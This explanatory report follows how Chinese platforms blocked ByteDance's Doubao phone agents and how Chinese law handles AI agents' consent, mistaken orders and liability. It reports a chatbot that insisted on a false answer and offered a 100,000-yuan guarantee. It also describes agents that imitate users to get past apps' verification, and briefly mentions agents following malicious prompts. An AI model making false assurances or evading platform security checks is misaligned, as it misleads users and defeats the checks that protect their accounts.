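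Someone who can't log in to WeChat can't use it to message friends or pay for lunch, even by hand, so blocking logins makes a phone with an AI assistant less useful than an ordinary one. WeChat said it had taken no deliberate action and that the phone might have triggered its existing security controls.

ByteDance gave way in stages. It first said that the assistant used its special permission only with the user's consent and did not make payments or verify identity. It then stopped the assistant from operating WeChat. On 5 December it also restricted the assistant's use for finance, some games and collecting points automatically, according to DoNews.

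Some media reported that regulators had summoned ByteDance's executives, but a source familiar with the matter denied it, according to TechNode's *ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone* (2025). When the Doubao team faced claims of a security flaw in February 2026, it accused its critics of maliciously exaggerating the risk but also said it had strengthened the phone's protection.

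### ByteDance asks permission

ByteDance tried a more cooperative approach with its second phone, the NaviX Ultra, which went on sale on 16 September 2026. The phone's assistant uses an app's own interface if one is available and otherwise operates the screen. Two days before the launch, ByteDance published the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), which allowed other companies to refuse screen automation.

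For the first 30 days, ByteDance's assistant would stay out of third-party apps unless their owners had agreed. After that, ByteDance would gradually let it into any app whose owner had not refused, starting with the less risky ones. Developers could also allow partial access, blocking the assistant from reading sensitive pages, typing, changing settings or deleting things, according to 萬, in *字節豆包手機推AI自動操作App 微信、淘寶等155款應用拒接入*.

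Many companies refused outright to give ByteDance's Doubao assistant access to their apps. The list of these apps that ByteDance published on 14 October contained 155 by most counts, though Yicai's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* counted 151. Tencent had 66, Alibaba 23, the short-video company Kuaishou 14 and Meituan 11. Together these four owned or were linked to 74% of the list, which even included the AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi. 联合早报's *豆包手机助手主动限制AI对金融类应用的操作能力* (2026) reports that a week later the list had grown to 166 and ByteDance had itself barred the assistant from operating banking, payment and credit apps.

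This left the assistant with ByteDance's and ZTE's own apps and a few others. 定焦One's *被半个互联网拒绝，豆包手机有解吗？* (2026) names Ctrip and the ride-hailing service Caocao among the outside apps that worked. One owner said the assistant could also compare prices on JD.com and fill a basket before handing over to the user for payment. JD.com had not worked in the first trials, according to 凤凰网's *豆包手机NaviX Ultra实测* (2026), but those took place during the 30-day waiting period.

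It is unclear how many people bought the phone. More than 380,000 reserved one on JD.com, and Nubia announced that first-day sales had passed 100 million yuan in one second. That is about 17,000 phones at the starting price of 5,999 yuan. The total may be much higher, but 定焦One notes that Nubia had released no further sales figures by mid-October.

### Testing the security argument

The platforms have good security reasons to be wary of agents. Sacks (2026) writes in *China’s Agentic AI Controversy* that when an agent taps through a banking app as its owner would, the bank can't reliably tell the two apart. For example, a bank's software might check for sudden changes in how a customer uses the app. An agent following its owner's instructions could trigger this check every day, but exempting agents from it would also help a thief who took over an agent.

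Privacy is also a problem, because the assistant sends images of the screen to ByteDance's servers at each step. An industry expert said that ByteDance did not store these images or use them to train its models. But if the assistant opens a group chat, it may also send messages from other people who have not agreed to this. One user posted a video in which a bank balance from the phone also appeared on other devices logged in to Doubao.

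The phone's defenders argue that users own their accounts and should be free to choose a tool to operate them. They say the platforms are citing security to protect their control of customers and data. They can point out that phone makers' own assistants had similar system permissions and met less resistance. But phone makers used these permissions less aggressively, according to 数智前线's *微信AI，能避开豆包手机的窘境吗？* (2026), so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

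If security were the only reason for refusing access, one might expect companies to block AI only from their payment pages. Kuaishou refused access to all 14 of its apps, although finding a funny video is much less dangerous than moving money. A cautious company might still refuse all access, because page-by-page limits work only if ByteDance enforces them.

A purely commercial explanation doesn't work either, because the list includes China's three main telecoms operators and two large banks, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and China Merchants Bank, none of which depends on shopping advertisements. ByteDance also barred its assistant from financial apps, which suggests it accepted at least some of the banks' concerns.

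An episode in September supports Tencent's claim that its controls can react automatically. NaviX Ultra owners found that Tencent's game Honor of Kings was kicking them out. A reporter who had not switched on screen operation received a one-minute ban for using a "third-party" aid, according to 世界新聞網's *搭載豆包手機助手 NaviX Ultra玩「王者榮耀」遭無預警封號 官方致歉*. Tencent had little to gain from banning someone playing by hand. A technology blogger suggested that the game's security software had detected the phone's capabilities rather than any action by the AI.

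Many owners could play again by 2 October, although Yicai reported in mid-October that the cause was still unconfirmed. If the cause was automatic, Tencent's denial in December 2025 is more believable. But it would not explain why Tencent refused access to WeChat in October 2026, when it had a month to decide.

Tencent has used privacy to justify blocking before. In 2017 it reported Huawei to regulators over a phone that read people's WeChat conversations to suggest restaurants, according to Caixin. That was a serious intrusion. In 2020 it cited privacy again when it blocked links from two rival office apps, Alibaba's DingTalk and ByteDance's Feishu. A link does not normally let another company read a user's chats, so competition seems a more likely reason.

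### The same companies open their doors to others

Some of the companies that refused Doubao have given other assistants access, which makes it easier to see what they objected to. On 12 October the AI company StepFun released an early version of STEPX Neo, an assistant that uses only functions other companies have chosen to open, without reading the screen or imitating taps. StepFun has signed up nearly 100 partners, including Alipay, Meituan and the ride-hailing company Didi, all three of which turned down ByteDance's screen-operating agent.

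The partners may have preferred StepFun's method, or a company that doesn't run a huge shopping business. ByteDance's other assistant, Xiaodou, helps to separate these explanations. Alibaba's Amap refused to let Doubao operate its app through the screen, but Xiaodou offers users a connection to Amap, 聯合新聞網 reports. The rival is the same in both cases and only the method differs, so Alibaba seems willing to serve a competitor's assistant when it can decide what the assistant may do, at least for maps.

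Meituan's deal with StepFun supports the commercial explanation. Meituan opened its errand service but kept its food delivery closed. Both services need an address, a payment and a courier, so the security risks should be similar. Food delivery is much more valuable to Meituan, and restaurants pay to appear prominently in its app.

In June 2026, Alibaba also began admitting agents from KFC, Luckin, airlines and other companies to Qwen (Li, 2026, *Alibaba opens Qwen to KFC, Luckin Coffee, and airlines*). Luckin stands to gain new customers, and Qwen can offer its users coffee from one of China's best-known chains. Alibaba lets these businesses sell through its assistant, but it refuses to let ByteDance's assistant shop in Taobao, which is the access ByteDance wanted.

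Tencent's terms for Xiaowei give the owner of each mini-program a similar choice. The owner of a simple mini-program only has to switch on an authorisation in the settings. A business that handles sales, medical care or government services should apply for the developer mode, where it decides which functions Xiaowei can use. The first trial included 13 companies.

| Assistant | How it reaches another company's service | Who has to agree | What it can't reach |
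|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao on the first phone | Works the screen | The user | WeChat, Taobao and others, after they restricted it |
| Doubao on the second phone | Uses interfaces, or the screen if there is none | The user, and the app's owner may refuse | 166 apps by 21 October 2026, plus other financial apps |
| STEPX Neo | Uses interfaces that companies open | The user and the company | WeChat, and Meituan's food delivery |
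| Xiaowei | Uses mini-programs | The user and the developer | Anything the developer keeps closed |

When a company doesn't reply, ByteDance's protocol for Doubao's second phone eventually lets the assistant in, while Tencent's rules for Xiaowei keep it out. This small difference could determine whether an assistant can use most of WeChat's millions of mini-programs, because many of their owners may never look at the settings.

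### What a company loses when it only fills the order

A delivery platform that accepts orders from another company's assistant still gets its commission, but it loses the chance to show the customer other restaurants, suggest a dessert or sell the top position. Ma Jihua, a telecoms and internet analyst, told 定焦One that such a platform could end up only managing couriers. He compared this to WeChat's effect on China's phone companies, which still carried people's messages but lost the business of selling texts.

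Zhang Yi of iiMedia expects a similar loss for Tencent if an outside AI books hotels through WeChat's mini-programs. Tencent would keep the payment fee and its share of the sale, but lose the revenue from ads that users would otherwise see before booking.

Zhang also distinguished between asking an assistant to buy something from JD.com and asking it to buy something without naming a shop. In the first case, the assistant saves the customer some work. In the second, it chooses the shop, so sellers have less reason to pay JD.com or Taobao for a high ranking. 萬 suggests they might spend that money on reaching the assistant's users instead.

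A brand that sells its own products has less to fear from an outside assistant than a marketplace does. Luckin makes its money from coffee, so it still earns from an order placed through Qwen. Taobao makes much of its money by deciding which sellers' products people see first, and an outside assistant would take over that decision. This may be why KFC, Luckin and the airlines were among the first to join Qwen, while the big marketplaces turned ByteDance away.

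The pattern has exceptions. Ctrip mostly sells other companies' rooms and flights, yet it was not on ByteDance's October list. Pinduoduo refused, even though it competes on low prices and might have been expected to welcome an assistant that looks for the cheapest product.

Brands may also come to regret opening their services to assistants. A customer who uses Luckin's own app sees its new drinks and coupons. If she asks an assistant for "a latte", she might get a Luckin today and a rival's coffee next week without noticing. Luckin then has to persuade the company that runs the assistant as well as the customer, perhaps by paying a higher commission.

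ByteDance could lose advertising revenue too, because people who let an assistant pick a video or a jacket spend less time browsing Douyin. ByteDance already charges local businesses extra fees on sales through Doubao, and Zhang thinks such fees could make up for the loss if the new sales are worth more than the lost advertising.

After the first phone's launch, Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer science professor at SMU in Singapore, proposed a compromise in which apps could charge agents for access and the two sides could share revenue. That might work for food delivery or tickets, where both sides gain from an extra order. 覃相, an AI software engineer who spoke to 定焦One, thought that money alone would rarely persuade WeChat, Taobao or Alipay to allow access, because they would also give up user relationships, data and the power to recommend.

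### Phone makers want the same position

Caixin reports that most phone makers declined to give ByteDance the system access it wanted, partly because they are building their own assistants. OPPO was willing to work with outside companies on language models but preferred to design for itself how people interact with its assistant. Honor uses models from StepFun, which has no super-app to promote.

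ZTE had less to lose because its share of the smartphone market had fallen to 1.5% in 2019, and an unusual phone was a chance to get noticed. Guo Tianxiang, an analyst at the research firm IDC, says working with Doubao also helps smaller makers such as Lenovo, another of ByteDance's more willing partners, catch up without paying for all the development themselves.

Guo thinks Huawei and Apple are in the strongest position because they have their own operating systems. Other makers of Android phones earn money from preinstalled apps, app stores and search, so a fight with the big internet companies could be expensive for them. 覃相 expects that if the stronger manufacturers want Doubao's model, they will buy it but keep the accounts, the data and the assistant's place on the phone, which would make ByteDance their supplier.

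Huawei is developing an operating-system agent that coordinates apps without bypassing them, according to 聯合新聞網. Xiaomi announced AI models in March for its phones and cars, so its assistant could take a dinner request while the customer drives home.

When Pony Ma warned on 13 May of a "land grab" for AI services, Tencent was competing with phone makers as well as Alibaba and ByteDance. In late 2025, WeChat users had already reported that Huawei's assistant could no longer start WeChat calls, and Sacks writes that Tencent may have blocked it.

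Tencent has since agreed to let phone makers' assistants, including Honor's, send WeChat certain commands. If someone asks her phone to message her mother, the phone passes the request to WeChat, which sends the message. Tencent can decide which requests to accept and doesn't have to let another company's AI read the screen. It has made no similar offer for ByteDance's phone, but it also has much less to gain there, since the big manufacturers have hundreds of millions of users.

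### Must the app agree as well as the user?

Under the central proposal, which Chinese lawyers call "dual authorisation", an agent would need permission from both the user and the app. Suppose a woman asks her phone to buy a rice cooker on Taobao. Under dual authorisation, Alibaba could block the agent even though the phone, the account and the money are hers. If her permission were enough, Alibaba would have to let in an agent that it hadn't tested and might not be able to tell from a thief.

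An industry standards committee sided with the platforms on the day the first Doubao phone went on sale. Its guidelines barred agents from getting around an app's verification by imitating the user. Li, Lv and Zheng report that the committee also expected workable dual authorisation to take time. The platforms could cite the guidelines even though they are not law.

#### The Guangzhou order

On 30 April 2026, the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered the developer of an AI agent to stop developing and operating it immediately, according to MLex's *China court orders halt to AI agent in landmark unfair competition case* (2026). The agent was open-source software that used a phone's accessibility service, a feature meant for people with disabilities, to tap and type in a platform's app without the platform's permission. The developer also had to withdraw the download and delete its tutorials and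 certain data.

浪潮不癫 (2026), in *智能体第一案，判了什么*, calls this China's first injunction of its kind against an agent and thinks it drew a clear line for products like the Doubao phone. That may be too strong, because the order is an interim measure, which a court can grant before it decides a case. The order also concerns whether an agent may get around a platform's defences. Whether competition law allows a dominant platform to keep out every outside agent is a separate question.

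The same commentary compares the order with Amazon's case against the American AI company Perplexity, whose browser agent shopped on Amazon for its users. Amazon won a preliminary injunction, but an appeals court later set it aside. The court reasoned that the user was the one visiting Amazon and that the agent was only a tool (宁, 2026, *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？*). American platforms may still be able to block agents under their terms of service, and Amazon blocked Meta's assistant Muse 13 days after its launch.

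#### Competition law and the regulators

Many speakers at a Fudan University law school seminar in September also saw the agent as the user's tool. 宁 reports broad agreement that agents should not need separate permission from a platform for most everyday tasks, though payments and other sensitive actions might need an extra check. These are the views of academics and lawyers, and Chinese courts don't have to follow them.

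Zhai Wei, a competition-law scholar, identified two possible arguments against a platform that blocks agents. A dominant platform that refuses access without good reason may be breaking the Anti-Monopoly Law. A platform that blocks agents may also be breaking a ban on "malicious incompatibility" in the law against unfair competition. Another speaker, the lawyer Jiang Guoqiang, warned that dominance is hard to prove in China. He preferred the European Union's approach, which imposes special duties on the largest platforms in advance.

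One speaker said that EU rules require a large platform that lets its own assistant use a service to offer rivals equal access. The closest Chinese equivalent would require Taobao to give ByteDance's Doubao the same access it gives Alibaba's own Qwen. Alibaba could reply that Qwen uses tool calls, which are easier to control than taps on a screen. Equal treatment might then mean giving ByteDance the same tools, which would answer much of the security argument but leave Alibaba with the commercial loss.

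Competition law could restrain ByteDance too. Sacks describes a proposal to regulate AI agents themselves as gatekeepers, so that Doubao could not direct shoppers to Douyin's shops. Without such a rule, forcing Taobao to open could move the power to favour one's own business from Alibaba to ByteDance.

Chinese regulators have so far moved cautiously in public. Industry contacts told Sacks in December 2025 that officials were watching how people used the phone before deciding what to do. In June 2026, according to 經濟通, seven government departments published a plan for platforms to open more of their resources, with three batches of lists to be published by 2028. The plan is mainly meant to help smaller businesses work with platforms, so it is unclear how much it would help a rival as large as ByteDance.

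The Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI disputes on 7 September. The court told judges to curb monopolistic and unfair uses of AI and to protect equal opportunities to develop and use the technology, according to Mondaq's *中国最高法发布《涉人工智能纠纷案件意见》* (2026). ByteDance could cite those principles to demand an equal opportunity, while Tencent could use them to argue that unauthorised tapping is unfair.

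On 4 November Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Ant, Douyin and others launched a voluntary pact with a state-backed research institute. The 20 founding organisations promised to develop open interfaces, make clear what an agent is authorised to do and who is responsible, and leave users in final control of important matters, as 联合早报's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) reports. The pact favours negotiated access, which most of these companies already prefer. A practical test would be whether Alibaba and Tencent let ByteDance's assistant into Taobao and WeChat through an interface, now that all three groups have signed the pact.

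## What Chinese law says about consent and mistaken orders

China has no dedicated AI law, although the State Council's plan for 2026 called for faster work on one, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. A customer whose assistant orders the wrong thing must therefore rely on ordinary contract, consumer and payment law, most of which predates assistants that can shop. If she pressed "confirm" and the seller filled the order correctly, she will probably bear the loss unless she can return the goods.

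Qwen's conversion of a request for one strawberry cake for four people into an order for four cakes is a good test case. The columnist noticed in time, but suppose another customer doesn't. She presses "confirm", pays 600 yuan through Alipay and receives four perfectly good cakes at 150 yuan each. She wanted only one, so the mistake has cost her 450 yuan.

### The customer and the bakery

Under Article 491 of the Civil Code and Article 49 of the E-Commerce Law, a contract normally exists once a customer chooses a listed product and successfully submits the order. Article 48 of the E-Commerce Law adds that a contract made through an automated system binds the party using the system. The wording covers buyers as well as sellers, though lawmakers were probably thinking of shops' ordering software.

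A legal commentary in Yicai, *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (2026), reaches the same result with a different argument. It argues that an order the AI places from the user's own account, within the authority she gave, should count as hers, as if a human agent had placed it. This is only an analogy, because an AI has no legal personality.

The customer may have a remedy under Article 147 of the Civil Code, which lets people ask a court or arbitrator to cancel a contract they made under a "serious misunderstanding". The Supreme People's Court's 2022 interpretation of the code includes mistakes about quantity, and applies the same test when a third party misstates someone's wishes. The customer would have to prove that she thought she was buying one cake, and apply within 90 days of discovering the mistake. Carelessness doesn't automatically defeat her claim, but a screen that plainly showed "4" would make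 it harder to believe.

Even winning might not help her much. After a cancellation, each side returns what it received or pays its value, and a party at fault compensates the other. The bakery did nothing wrong and can't resell three old cakes, so she could easily end up owing it the 450 yuan she was trying to recover.

Her case is stronger if the confirmation screen showed only the total price. Article 50 of the E-Commerce Law requires online businesses to let customers correct input errors before they submit an order, and she could hardly have corrected a quantity she wasn't shown.

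For many goods, she wouldn't need to prove a mistake, because Article 25 of the Consumer Protection Law lets people return most online purchases within seven days of delivery without giving a reason. If Qwen had ordered a 600-yuan jacket in the wrong size, she could send it back in good condition and pay perhaps 12 yuan in postage.

The right does not cover fresh and perishable goods or goods made to order, so it excludes the cakes and would exclude a milk tea. It also does not cover services, so a hotel booking depends on the hotel's cancellation terms. Drinks, meals and travel were among the first errands Chinese assistants took on, and they are also the hardest for customers to undo. The sums are usually small, which limits the harm but also means almost nobody will go to court over them.

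### The assistant's provider and the payment company

In its September opinion on AI disputes, the Supreme People's Court told judges to apply the ordinary fault rule unless a statute sets a stricter one. Judges should consider how autonomous the AI is, what its developer and provider could have done to prevent harm, and how well the user could foresee and control it. The confirmation button weakens the customer's case because it gave her control. She would have a better case if she could show that Alibaba knew Qwen often confused the number of guests with the number of cakes and had done nothing about it.

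The same opinion provides for product liability, but only for AI products in physical form. A phone with a built-in assistant might qualify. Even then, liability depends on whether a defect creates an unreasonable danger to people or property, and it would be hard to argue that an order for too much cake does so.

She could also argue that Alibaba had agreed to carry out a task for her. Under Article 929 of the Civil Code, a paid helper is liable for ordinary fault, but an unpaid one is liable only for intent or gross negligence. Qwen is free to use, though a court might hesitate to call Alibaba unpaid when it also earns money from sellers. Any helper who exceeds its instructions must pay for the resulting loss. The customer would argue that Alibaba exceeded hers because she asked for one cake, but Alibaba would respond that she approved four. There appears to be no published ruling on whether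 this article applies to AI assistants.

Alipay has the strongest defence. Article 55 of the E-Commerce Law requires users to check the amount and the payee before they pay, and makes the payment company liable for payment errors unless it can prove it did not cause them. Alipay sent the right amount to the right bakery, so there was no payment error.

A lawsuit would depend on records that the companies hold. Platforms must keep transaction information for at least three years, but that may not include the conversation in which she asked for one cake. The court's opinion, which Mondaq reproduces, helps her somewhat, because if a company controls electronic evidence and refuses to produce it without good reason, judges may accept her account of what it contains.

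### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

The closest Chinese court case concerns a false promise, not a mistaken order. In June 2025 a man named Liang asked a chatbot about a college, and it described a campus incorrectly. When he objected, it repeated that the description was right and offered him 100,000 yuan if it turned out to be wrong. After he showed it the college's admissions information, it replied that it had been wrong and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, according to 浙江法治报 (2026).

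The court ruled against him. It held that an AI cannot make a legally binding declaration or act as a messenger, agent or representative for someone else's, so the chatbot's promise did not bind the company. The provider still had to warn users clearly about the service's limits and take the industry's usual steps to make its answers reliable. The court found that it had done both, and neither side appealed, as 浙江法治报 later reported.

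By this reasoning, an assistant's assurance that "the bakery will take these back" might have no legal force unless the bakery or the platform had agreed to it. But the chatbot in this case only provided information. A court could treat an assistant differently if a company had deliberately given it the power to create orders, and a shop that sells through such an assistant can't reasonably disown every order that comes through it.

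The ruling also makes it less clear how a customer could rely on the 2022 interpretation, which covers wishes that a "third party" passed on wrongly. If an AI can't be a messenger, she may have to argue that Alibaba was the third party, or that she misunderstood what she was confirming. One internet court's reasoning does not bind other Chinese courts.

However, People's Court Daily, the court system's newspaper, mentions another case in which a provider was held liable after its AI invented a criminal charge. That case did not involve shopping either.

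### When nobody pressed "confirm"

Suppose the customer had told an assistant in advance to buy a birthday cake on Friday for no more than 200 yuan, and to pay without asking her. If it bought an ugly cake for 180 yuan, she would probably have to accept it, because the purchase met her conditions.

If an AI assistant spent 600 yuan at a bakery without the user's confirmation, her position would be much stronger than if she had confirmed the order. Under Article 57 of the E-Commerce Law, the payment company bears the loss from an unauthorised payment unless it can prove that the user was at fault. She might also not be bound by the contract, since agents who exceed their authority do not normally bind the person they act for. The bakery could argue that it reasonably believed the order was genuine, as the Civil Code sometimes protects people who rely on an agent's apparent authority.

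| Party | She confirmed four cakes | The assistant broke her 200-yuan limit |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Probably bears the loss | Probably doesn't, if she can prove the limit |
| Assistant's provider | Pays only if she can prove fault, perhaps gross negligence | More likely to pay, because it exceeded her instructions |
| Shopping platform | Pays only if it broke a duty of its own, for example by hiding the quantity | The same |
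| Bakery | Keeps the money | May have to refund her, unless it reasonably relied on the order |
| Payment company | Owes nothing | Probably pays first, unless she was at fault |

These outcomes follow from the general statutes, and no court is known to have ruled on either version of the case. The hardest disputes would involve vague instructions. If she had said only "sort out the birthday", it would be hard to say whether four cakes exceeded what she had authorised. The Yicai commentary notes this problem with one-off, general authorisations and recommends that users authorise specific tasks.

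If the assistant buys without her confirmation, she may have better rights to return some goods. Sellers can exclude certain products from the seven-day rule, such as goods near their expiry date, only if the consumer confirms the exclusion for that particular purchase. A seller that doesn't get this confirmation can't refuse the return. It is also unsettled whether an assistant can give the confirmation for her.

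### Consent to read her data

The Personal Information Protection Law generally requires informed consent, but a company may also use data that it needs to perform a contract with the user, such as the address for a cake delivery. For sensitive information, Article 29 requires "separate consent". The user must agree specifically to that use, so a single "agree" button for the entire service isn't enough.

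| What the assistant reads | How the law would probably treat it | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase history | Ordinary data, unless it reveals something like an illness | General consent, or none if the order requires it |
| A delivery address | Usually ordinary data | The same |
| Her movements over time | Sensitive | Separate |
| Her payment account | Sensitive | Separate |
| Her screen | Depends on what is showing | Separate for any sensitive content |

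It is less clear whether a company still needs separate consent when it must use sensitive data to fulfil an order, so asking for consent is safer.

Screen reading is the most awkward case because neither the user nor the company knows in advance what will appear. An assistant that opens a chat to find a friend's address may also read about the friend's divorce. The user can consent to the use of her own data but not her friend's.

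A company normally also needs separate consent to pass personal data to another company, and it must name the recipient and explain the purpose. This affects assistants because a single order can involve a model provider, a shop, a payment company and a courier. The requirement applies even between affiliates, such as the companies that own Qwen and Alipay.

The user can withdraw her consent later. A company can't refuse to serve her because she withholds data that the service doesn't need, so Qwen could require an address for a cake order but not two years of purchase history. If misuse of her data causes her harm, the company must prove it was not at fault, which puts her in a better position to sue over a leaked address than over a mistaken order.

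An assistant with a record of what someone usually pays could also help a seller charge her more. In its opinion, the Supreme People's Court addresses unfair pricing by algorithm and tells judges to consider whether a business set an individual's terms based on her preferences, browsing history or willingness to pay.

### Official rules for agents

Most of the 2026 documents on agents are guidance or voluntary promises. These are the most relevant ones:

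| Date | Document and issuer | Force | On confirmation and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Implementation Opinions on AI agents, from the internet regulator and two other state bodies | Government policy, not a statute | Users keep the final decision and can see what the agent does |
| By early July | National standards on connecting agents, GB/Z 185—2026 | Technical guidance | Identity credentials, so that others can trace an agent's actions |
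| 24 August | Convention on agent payments, from the Payment and Clearing Association of China | Self-regulation by members | Firms check that the user intends to pay, and let her look up information |
| 7 September | Supreme People's Court opinion | Guidance for judges | Consequences for withholding evidence |
| 4 November | Agent convention from 20 organisations | Voluntary | Users keep final control of important matters |

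The May document comes closest to a general code for agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes it as meant to both promote and regulate agents. According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, high-risk fields such as healthcare and public safety will face mandatory standards and product recalls, while low-risk fields, which presumably include ordering a cake, will rely on self-regulation. The May document also includes plans for a national platform that would give agents digital identities, and Yicai reports that the standards include identity codes and credentials.

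The payment convention requires members to sign an agreement with each user that sets out what the agent may do and who is responsible, and to use safeguards such as transaction limits. A senior official at the association said the principle is that whoever provides the payment service is responsible, according to Yicai. Before launching agents that start payments on their own, members must notify the association, test the service, and arrange human support and a way to reverse mistakes. This appears to cover arrangements like Taobao's delegated purchase.

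Members must also handle complaints and make it easy to turn off agent payments, Xinhua reports. The convention is voluntary and can't give customers the same rights as a statute. It does have some official weight, because the association drew it up under the central bank's guidance and a deputy governor, Lu Lei, urged the industry three days later to carry it out, according to 經濟通.

The China Internet Association released a separate voluntary pact on personal data in July, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). Agents built into phones may face stricter rules. People's Daily Online reported on 12 November that preinstalled agents would have to be certified.

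The clearest rule on labelling advertising is an older one, Article 40 of the E-Commerce Law, which requires shopping platforms to mark paid placements in search results as advertisements. An assistant that shows three cakes in a chat is doing something very similar to a search engine, but Article 40 does not mention conversations. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that regulators have punished apps over AI labels, including ByteDance's video editor Jianying. Those labels identify content made by AI, not placements paid for by sellers.

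### Disclaimers and compensation

A blanket disclaimer in the terms of Qwen, Doubao or Alipay would not necessarily protect the company. Under the Civil Code, a business must draw attention to standard terms that limit its liability, and courts can strike out terms that limit it unreasonably. A business also can't exclude liability for property losses it causes deliberately or through gross negligence. But if the company used its terms to ask users to check every order before confirming it, courts would probably uphold that term, and it would be enough to defeat many claims.

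Alipay says its "Full Compensation" programme covers purchases through outside agents, but protecting an account from theft is different from refunding an order the account holder approved. ZhongAn's (众安在线) *网络支付账户资金损失保险条款（互联网 2026 版）* (2026), which insures Alipay, WeChat Pay and online bank accounts, covers losses when criminals steal passwords or security tools, or use stolen identity documents or bank cards to open an account. It excludes gross negligence by the account holder, and it would pay the woman with four cakes nothing because nobody stole from her.

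Alipay's sister company Ant International has gone further outside mainland China. In June it announced AgentSafePay, which extends its payment protection to transactions carried out by an AI, according to 星島頭條. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* reports that the company's new business account for agents covers all losses when an agent misreads an instruction or follows a malicious prompt. Chinese consumers would want the same promise, but the account is for businesses.

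Such a promise might be affordable for small errands. If two orders in 100 went wrong despite confirmation and the average order cost 20 yuan, refunding the failed ones would cost an average of 0.40 yuan per order placed, far less than the subsidies Alibaba paid in February. False claims may be the bigger obstacle, since anyone who regretted a purchase could blame the AI.

A reliable record of the original request would make false claims easier to reject. In April the state-backed card network UnionPay published a framework that turns a request into a structured instruction with limits, stores it and checks it when the agent pays. UnionPay had completed five live test transactions by then, including a flight purchase, but its rules for errors and disputes still needed work. In September Ant Group's chief executive, Han Xinyi, acknowledged that the industry had done relatively little on authorisation,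 identity and the assessment of agents, according to 聯合新聞網's *從KYC到「KYA」！AI支付進入場景落地比拼時期* (2026). He thought users would need time to trust agents with their transactions.
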